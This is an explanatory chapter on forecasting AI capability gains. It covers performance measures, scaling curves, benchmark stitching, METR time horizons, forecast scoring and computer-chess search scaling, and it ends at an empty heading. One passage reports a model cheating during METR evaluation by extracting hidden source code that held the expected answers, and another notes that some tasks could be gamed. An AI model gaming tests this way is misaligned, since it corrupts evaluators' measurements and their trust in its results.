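# Forecasting AI capability gains from a technology's mechanism and past trends

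## What a capability forecast is and what it can be built from

A capability forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by some future date. Governments use these forecasts to decide when to write rules, and companies use them to decide how much hardware to buy. People have made them since the field began in the 1950s, and some forecasts have greatly overestimated or underestimated progress.

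In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a lecture given in November 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, after forty years and many doublings of computing power, as the economics blog Conversable Economist noted in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A more recent forecast underestimated progress. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022 and to be slightly above 50% in 2025. It reached 50.3% in June 2022, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*.

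A correction that fixed the chess forecast would have made the mathematics forecast worse. Someone judging a forecast therefore needs to know what it is based on, because knowing that forecasters "tend to be too optimistic", or too cautious, doesn't help.

The question has become more pressing because scores now change within the period an ordinary planning document covers. ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, came out in March 2025 as a harder successor to an earlier test. By 20 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and its human authors checked. Forecasts go out of date as quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits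 a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI systems would be able to complete by the end of the year. By early March, its author already thought the forecast was clearly too conservative.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that anyone can score includes a measure, a value on that measure, a date and a probability. Most public claims about AI lack at least two of these.

In their lecture, Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". They gave a date but no probability, and they didn't specify which critics would have to accept the music, or how many. They also mentioned that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing. Depending on how strict the judge was, the prediction could have counted as fulfilled that same evening or remained unfulfilled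 for decades.

It could be rewritten as "By 14 November 1967, at least three of five named newspaper critics, listening without knowing the composer, will give a piece composed by a computer program 7 or more out of 10. Probability: 60%." (The thresholds are invented.) Five critics' scores are a poor measure of aesthetic value, but two people who disagree about aesthetic value can still agree on whether this forecast came true.

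Sarma and colleagues point out, however, that forecasting platforms must choose concrete criteria for "artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. These criteria are narrower than the broad idea and easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably too early for anyone who has the broad idea in mind. Concrete wording can also leave room for dispute. *Hurtling through 2026* discusses its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. The author first decided that events had refuted the prediction, then found the case more ambiguous.

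The choice of measure also determines which kind of event is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widely available products use it, and when it visibly affects the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Nearly all the forecasts in the following chapters on AI history are about when a capability first exists.

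### Mechanism, trend and judgement

The *mechanism* of a system is the process that produces its performance. For example, a chess program searches through moves and replies, and a language model is a network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An *input* is a measurable quantity that goes into the process, such as training data, research effort or *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run the system. A forecast from mechanism assumes that the process will stay the same and that more of the input will keep improving performance at a known rate.

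*Trend extrapolation* extends a curve fitted to past results. It assumes that the causes of past gains, known or unknown, will continue to have the same effect.

Expert judgement comes from asking people, and it assumes that they know something relevant and can express it as a number. They may be AI researchers or *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give knowledge of the field relative to skill at forecasting, so it is unclear which group to prefer.

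In practice, forecasts combine the three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests onto one capability scale and extends the trend, which gives a gain of 1.8 units over the three years to October 2028, twice the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated later progress. That is a decent result for a naive forecast, though it is only one short test. The paper says the trend could change if growth in compute slows or if AI systems speed up AI research. Both are claims about mechanism, and neither change can be foreseen from the trend alone.

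Mechanism forecasts have the reverse weakness, since they usually rely on a hidden judgement. For example, one influential family of models estimates when available compute will match that of the human brain. Estimates of the brain's compute differ by orders of magnitude, so the forecaster has to choose one.

### Measures of performance

The *Elo rating* is a scale of playing strength, first built for chess, on which only the gap between two players matters. If player A is rated D points above player B, A's expected score per game is

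E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. The conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same .76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points. An expected score of 76% does not mean that A wins 76 games in a hundred: 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses come to the same thing. The scale has no top, which makes it convenient for long trends.

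A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks, and the score is usually the share a system gets right, so 350 correct answers to 500 questions is a score of 70%. A benchmark has reached *saturation* when the best scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer show progress.

*Loss* is a language model's average prediction error on text, and lower is better. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word), and its loss on that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. If it gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if it gave 0.05, the loss is 3.00. The average over these two words is 1.84. Training lowers this average. People care more about how well a model performs tasks such as answering exam questions or repairing software, which researchers call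 *downstream tasks*.

A model's capability on longer pieces of work can be expressed as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, not the model's.

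### Curves

A *power law* relates two quantities so that multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss L and compute C, it has the form L = a × C^(−b). Suppose b is 0.05 and the loss is now 3.00. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, bringing it to 2.67. Another tenfold increase brings it to 2.38, and a third to 2.12. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula of this general kind that relates performance to inputs such as compute, model size and data.

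Such curves are hard to read on ordinary graph paper, so people draw them on *logarithmic axes*, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Exponential growth, which multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Sarma and colleagues report that the 50% time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year, perhaps faster towards the end. The two kinds of straight line are easy to confuse, but they support different forecasts. An exponential trend is plotted against dates, so extending it gives a forecast for a particular date. Extending a power law in compute gives a forecast for a particular amount of compute, and dating that forecast requires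 a further estimate of when somebody will use that much.

Scores with a floor and a ceiling tend to follow an *S-shaped curve*, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The Elo formula produces such a curve for a program that starts 400 points below a fixed opponent and gains exactly 200 points a year.

| Year | Rating gap | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% |
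| 1 | −200 | 24% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | +200 | 76% |
| 4 | +400 | 91% |

The program improves at a constant rate. Someone who watches only its results and draws a straight line through years 0 and 1 will predict 69% for year 4, which is far too low. A line through years 1 and 2 gives 102% for the same year.

A benchmark can behave like the fixed opponent. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models bunched together in the high 80s. The flattening shows that the test was running out of room to measure improvement, but we cannot determine from MMLU whether the models' improvement also slowed.

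The early part of an S-shaped curve is a harder problem because it looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Data from the early years fit both curves, which diverge only after the forecast has been published. Researchers still disagree about which shape fits AI progress as a whole. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an alternative to exponential growth.

### Stating and scoring uncertainty

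A forecast of a quantity should be a probability distribution. Its *median* is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, and an *interval* is a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. In the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the crowd's median for one date was 76.3%, with the middle half of its probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The outcome was 69.6%, just below that range. This is a mild miss, since 50% intervals should miss the outcome about half the time. A result far outside a 95% interval would be much stronger evidence that something had gone wrong with the forecast.

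*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty events and about fourteen happen, she is well calibrated at that level; if only nine happen, she has probably been overconfident. Checking calibration requires many resolved questions, and there are none for the largest claims about AI. Good calibration on questions about next year's test scores may not carry over to questions about 2045.

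Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows that 30% of a certain kind of event happen can say "30%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without identifying which events will happen. The *Brier score* penalises this as well. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If a forecaster says 80% on ten questions and eight of the events happen, her average is 0.16. She would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time and 0.20 by saying she was certain that every event would happen, so exaggeration worsens her score even when she is mostly right.

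Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, because easy questions improve everyone's score. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with people on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models scored ostensibly better than the crowd but significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

### The order of the work

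A forecaster starts with the measure, because a forecast built on a faulty measure is unreliable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the data, because new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale and few records linked a system's scores to the resources behind it.

Once a forecaster has chosen a measure, she looks for the input that drives it. Computer chess is the clearest example of this relationship. She then asks whether the mechanism is about to change, as it did in computer Go. Before using either game to forecast other systems, she has to decide how far the comparison holds. For language models, she can fit a scaling law to the loss, work out what a given loss would mean for performance on particular downstream tasks, and estimate when the necessary compute will be available.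 For forecasts a year or two ahead, she can compare the result with itemised estimates and forecasting tournaments. For distant milestones, she will rely more on surveys of researchers. Once the forecast date has passed, she scores the forecast and, if it was wrong, finds out which of these steps caused the error.

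## Choosing the measure to forecast

When Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion, they chose a single event as their measure. Such a forecast is easy to check, and sometimes the event itself matters most. But an event happens once, so there is no series of past results to extend. For forty years a human still held the title, but that didn't show how close the programs were. Luck also affects the date. By the Elo formula, a program rated 100 points below the champion has an expected score of 36% per game, which is enough to win a short match now and then.

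Elo ratings show how close the programs are, because every game adds information. They are the best choice for a long trend in anything two players can compete at. But an Elo-type scale gives only the chance of beating another player, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. We can't infer from a chess program's rating of 2800 what else it can do.

A benchmark score can measure performance on tasks that have no opponent, and people can easily agree on whether a system has reached 80%. It suits forecasts a year or two ahead if the best systems are still some way below the maximum. However, equal increases in the score may not reflect equal increases in capability, and the trend cannot continue past the maximum. Researchers have therefore combined many tests into single scales, so that harder tests can extend the trend once systems approach the maximum on easier ones. These scales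 suit longer forecasts, but they depend on a statistical model that the forecaster needs to understand.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, treats a benchmark rather like a chess opponent. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

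The function σ is the *logistic function*, the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

An invented example shows how this compares models that took different sets of tests. Suppose both slopes are 1 and an old test has difficulty 0. Model A scores 73% on it, so its capability is 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. Model A also scores 27% on a new test. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, the new test has difficulty 2. Model B has taken only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability is 3. That puts B two units above A, and the formula gives B an expected score of 95% on the old test.

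With real data, nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them, along with the models' capabilities, from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. They then used a standard program to adjust all the values together to minimize the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link one test to another.

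Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, so the data don't determine the scale's zero point or, for a similar reason, the size of its unit. They set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so the steady rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

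Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of those researchers work, turned the method into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new scores arrive. The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to an Epoch AI overview. It keeps the same formula but now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its method page compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

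| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A forecaster can use the last row to estimate how long a benchmark will stay useful. In Epoch's data from September 2026, the frontier had recently been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the best models would take two and a half years to move through the middle of WeirdML's score range and eleven months to move through the middle of ARC-AGI's.

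Sources disagree on whether equal distances on the index represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the intervals, so the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. His objection weakens any argument that depends on the trend being a straight line, but it doesn't affect the ranking of models.

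A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, than their overall capability implied, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A forecast of "ECI 175" therefore has to specify which edition of the index will be used to judge it.

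### Fitting a time horizon

A time horizon replaces the abstract unit with human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. When it has no reliable times, it mainly uses expert estimates. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Each model then attempts each task several times.

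METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve that it fits to these attempts. The chance that a model succeeds on a task of length t is

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, both fitted separately for each model. Because t enters as a logarithm, going from ten minutes to twenty has the same effect inside the brackets as going from four hours to eight.

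METR reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. These two figures determine the curve. The 50% horizon gives h = 289 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the expression inside σ must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Since ln(289/27) = 2.371, β = 1.386/2.371 = 0.585. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, the expression is 0.585 × (ln 289 − ln 480) = −0.297, so the implied success rate is σ(−0.297), or about 43%.

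The curve is very flat. The same calculation gives 33% for sixteen-hour tasks, so a horizon of about five hours is far from a limit on what the model can do. The 43% figure also doesn't mean that the model has a nearly even chance on every eight-hour task. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

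The choice of success rate can reverse the ranking of two models. Opus 4.5 had the highest 50% horizon METR had published at the time, but its 80% horizon was shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A company that wants to hand work to a model without checking the results should therefore forecast the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

The 43% figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Varying h across that range while holding the slope fixed gives success rates from 30% to 63% on eight-hour tasks. The figures also predate a March 2026 correction, when METR removed a term from its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too flat. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

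METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it is only partly right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. They add that the same relationship can't be assumed to hold for longer tasks that METR has yet to write.

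*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connects the two scales with the formula horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), where the horizon is apparently in minutes. GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to about three hours, while METR originally measured 2 hours 18 minutes. The conversion is close enough to show roughly what the units mean, but a forecast that uses it has to include its error.

### Short lives and faulty items

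Some benchmarks now saturate before a two-year forecast can be checked. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had a best score of about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of 0.50% around its release in March 2026, 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September.

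This was hard to foresee from the low starting scores, because scores barely move at the bottom of an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that this flatness makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet.

Faulty problems can lower the highest score that a correct system can get on a benchmark. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, from The Decoder, reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up 16% of the benchmark, so a system that repaired all 500 programs correctly might have scored only about 84%. A forecaster who saw scores level off in the 80s could easily have blamed the models rather than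 the tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

FrontierMath had a similar problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the 5% and the 97.6% are scores on different sets of problems. The correction can't account for a rise of that size, but it would matter a great deal to a forecast that depended on the difference between 80% and 90%.

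METR's scale has changed in the same way. For its second set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was wrong or models could easily game the task. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, Opus 4.5's rose by 11% to 320 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A forecast of a particular number of minutes could therefore have been right on one set of tasks and wrong on the other.

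### The software around the model

A language model needs other software to take a test that involves many steps. This software, called a *harness* (or scaffold), presents the task, gives the model tools, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of the earlier work the model can still see. The benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme case of scores depending on the test set-up. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported same-day scores of 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare across companies. The higher score may be more relevant for forecasting what a customer could do with the best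 available set-up. Either choice is defensible, but a trend that switches between harnesses will show a jump that doesn't come from any improvement in the model.

The effect is often smaller. When METR ran the same original tasks on its old and new evaluation software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Differences of this size are well within METR's intervals, but they could still determine whether a forecast with a sharp threshold comes true.

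### Long tasks and runs that cheat

A tester can only measure a model's ability with a set that includes both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models failed. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had times from human attempts, and none was longer than 30 hours. Understanding AI noted that the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

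When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the set, small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. This happened because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them.

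Cheating causes uncertainty that better curve fitting can't remove. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Scoring such runs as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The usual rule probably understates what the model could have done without cheating, by an unknown amount, because a run that cheated might otherwise have succeeded.

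In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but people have to judge the results, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

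Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. METR's own results partly support this, since performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In another note, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

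### Checks on a proposed measure

- Name the decision that depends on the forecast, and ask whether reaching the forecast value would change it. A software horizon is a poor guide to office work done through a screen.
- Look at where the best systems stand today. Scores below about 10% or above 90% carry little information about capability.
- Estimate the value at the target date, and check that the measure has enough tasks at that level.
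- Read a sample of the items that leading systems fail, to find the real ceiling.
- Write the version, the harness, the success rate and the treatment of cheating into the forecast.
- For a fitted scale, find out how far the result moves under other reasonable fits, and make the forecast's interval at least that wide.
- Compare the trend with one from different tasks, preferably tasks that people have judged.

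## Finding the input that drives performance: computer chess

Elo ratings measured how well chess computers played, and from the mid-1970s the input that mattered most was the number of positions a machine could examine per second. Engineers could count this number and had a fair idea of how to increase it.

### How a chess program searches

A *ply* is a single move by one side, so White's move and Black's reply make two plies. A program lists the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each, and continues to a chosen depth in plies. At the end of each line it applies an *evaluation function*, a formula that turns a position into a number, for instance by adding up the pieces and adjusting for king safety. It then works backwards, taking the move with the best result at each of its own turns and assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

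Searching deeper helps because the evaluation is crude. If a queen captures a defended pawn, a program that searches one ply ahead counts an extra pawn, but one that searches two plies also finds the reply that captures the queen.

A full search takes too much computation. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a full search to 8 plies covers 30^8, or 656 billion, positions. Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, examined 160,000 positions a second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. At that speed, the 8-ply search for a single move would take 47 days.

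Programs avoid most of this work with *alpha-beta pruning*. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the material level. It then looks at a second move and finds that the opponent can win a knight in reply. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, since they could only make that move look worse. If the program looks at the strongest moves first, pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly the square root of the total. For 8 plies that is 810,000 positions, which Belle could search in five seconds. Real programs fall short of this because they don't know in advance which moves are strongest.

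With good pruning, then, each extra ply multiplies the work by about the square root of 30, which is 5.5. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, put the practical figure at six. The number of extra plies x that a doubling of speed buys follows from

6^x = 2, so x = ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39

Doubling the speed adds the same depth at any speed. Going from 1,000 positions a second to 2,000 adds 0.39 of a ply, and so does going from 100 million to 200 million. If each extra ply also adds the same number of rating points, every doubling of speed raises the rating by a fixed amount, and the rating plotted against speed on a logarithmic axis is a straight line. The fixed gain in depth follows from the size of a search tree, but the rating gain per ply had to be measured.

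Speed did not always look like the right input. Early programmers disagreed about whether programs should search every move to a fixed depth, the "brute force" approach, or recognise patterns and consider only promising moves, as people do. David Slate and Larry Atkin went back to brute force while revising their program for the 1973 computer championship, because the old version had become too complicated. They won, and other programmers began to switch, as UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) recounts. A forecaster in 1970 would have had to guess which approach would win before knowing which input to measure.

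Evidence that speed improves play came soon after. Hsu and colleagues report that a later version, Chess 4.5, played more than 200 points better on a supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was a tenth as fast. A tenfold speedup is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added at least 60 points on average.

### Thompson's experiments with Belle

In the late 1970s Thompson measured the value of search depth by making Belle play against itself. The two sides had the same evaluation function and differed only in how many plies they searched. In his first experiment, each version played twenty games against the version that searched one ply deeper, starting with 3 plies against 4 and ending with 8 against 9.

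The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating gap for an expected score s:

D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

For the deeper side, s is 0.8, which gives a gap of 241 points. The 4-ply version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the 5-ply version, a gap of 168 points. The average is close to 200 points a ply. Twenty games is a small sample, so one more point for the 3-ply version would have reduced the first gap to 191, and one fewer would have raised it to 301.

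Thompson's second experiment matched every search depth from 4 to 9 plies against every other, again for twenty games per pairing, or 300 games in total. Monty Newborn, another chess programmer, had suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points. Since each extra ply multiplied the work by 5.5, his rule implied a gain of about 250 points per ply. Thompson's results fitted the rule from 4 to 6 plies, but ratings rose more slowly at greater depths, and the curve began to bend at a rating of about 2000, below master level.

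If the bend was real, brute force might have stopped improving well below the world champion's level. According to Hsu and colleagues, later games between different machines and against people confirmed Thompson's basic slope, but the bend did not appear when faster machines arrived. Deep Thought, which Hsu began as a student at Carnegie Mellon University, played well above the level that Belle's curve implied for its speed. Hitech, a rival machine from the same university, also played above the curve, but by a smaller margin.

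They weren't sure why. Perhaps Belle hadn't been built with greater speed in mind. By the late 1980s the top programs also searched some lines much further than others, which had worked badly on slow computers, and deep searches may need different chess knowledge in the evaluation function. All of these explanations point to a problem with using Thompson's experiment as a forecast. He varied only the depth, to isolate its effect, but engineers who get a faster machine also rewrite the rest of the program to suit it.

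Thompson still drew a forecast from his curve. In an oral history recorded in 2005, he recalled that he could not tell where the curve would level off, but that his rough calculations suggested a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be comparable to the world champion. Belle was searching 8 at the time. Each additional ply took six times the work, so reaching 12 would require a machine 6^4, or 1,296, times as fast as Belle, searching 207 million positions a second.

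IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. It typically looked six to eight moves ahead, or 12 to 16 plies, according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. This is very close to Thompson's estimate, perhaps suspiciously so. He described the calculation two decades later, when the outcome was known, and Deep Blue searched its 12 plies with very different software.

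### Extending the rule to Deep Blue

Anyone who knew Belle's speed and rating could have tried a longer extrapolation. Levy (1984) reported in *The intelligent gamer* that Belle reached a rating of 2203 in September 1983. Going from its 160,000 positions a second to 200 million is a factor of 1,250, or 10.3 doublings.

Deep Blue never had an official rating, so its strength has to be estimated. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues put its predecessor, Deep Thought 2, at close to 2600 and about 200 points below Kasparov, which implies a rating of about 2800 for Kasparov. Deep Blue beat him 3½ to 2½, a score of 58%. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of 58 points, so roughly 2850 is a reasonable estimate for Deep Blue.

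| | Gain over 10.3 doublings | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of 100 points a doubling | 1,029 | about 3230 |
| Rule of 200 points a ply, at six times the speed per ply | 796 | about 3000 |
| Deep Blue, estimated | about 650 | about 2850 |

People often treated the two rules as the same. Hsu and colleagues give 200 points a ply and "close to 100" a doubling in the same sentence. But a ply takes a sixfold increase, or 2.58 doublings, so 200 points a ply is only about 77 a doubling. The difference hardly matters for one doubling, but over ten it adds up to more than 200 points, about the gap between Deep Thought 2 and Kasparov.

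Deep Blue's builders actually gained about 63 rating points per doubling. This figure is rough because Belle's rating was on the American scale and Deep Blue's estimated rating is on the international one. An error of 50 points in either rating would change the result by 5 points per doubling. Six games are also little evidence of a player's strength. If one of Deep Blue's wins had been a draw, the match would have been tied and the estimate would be 2800.

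Even the count of positions is open to argument. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, and *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives each a speed of 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. That makes about a billion positions a second in total, five times the usual figure. The usual figure is lower because many chips working on one search can't all stay usefully busy. A forecaster who counted the chips' raw speed would find 12.6 doublings and a gain of only 51 points per doubling.

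The machines in between show that the gain was uneven. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second when it lost to Kasparov in 1989, with a rating about 350 points below his. Deep Thought 2 examined 3 to 5 million a second.

| Machine | Positions a second | Approximate rating | Points per doubling since the previous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 160,000 | 2200 | |
| Deep Thought | 700,000 | 2450 | 120 |
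| Deep Thought 2 | 4 million | 2600 | 60 |
| Deep Blue | 200 million | 2850 | 45 |

Every figure in the last column could easily be off by a third. Still, the fall from the first step to the last is large, which suggests that returns do diminish, as Thompson said, but that he was wrong about where this would start to show. Hsu and colleagues saw no tapering, but they were writing before the last step.

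Speed doesn't account for all of these gains, because the software also improved at every step. Deep Blue's designers gave two thirds of each chip's area to the evaluation function, which scored features such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. They added an opening book drawn from 300,000 games and a database of five-piece endings. The program also followed forcing lines far beyond its basic depth, so in a typical position a 12-ply search reached about 36 plies along its longest line. Without these changes, the same increase in speed would presumably have added fewer than 63 points per doubling.

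An early hint of this came in 1983, when Cray Blitz, Robert Hyatt's program for Cray supercomputers, became world computer chess champion. It examined 40,000 to 50,000 positions a second, less than a third of Belle's speed.

### A forecast of the speed needed

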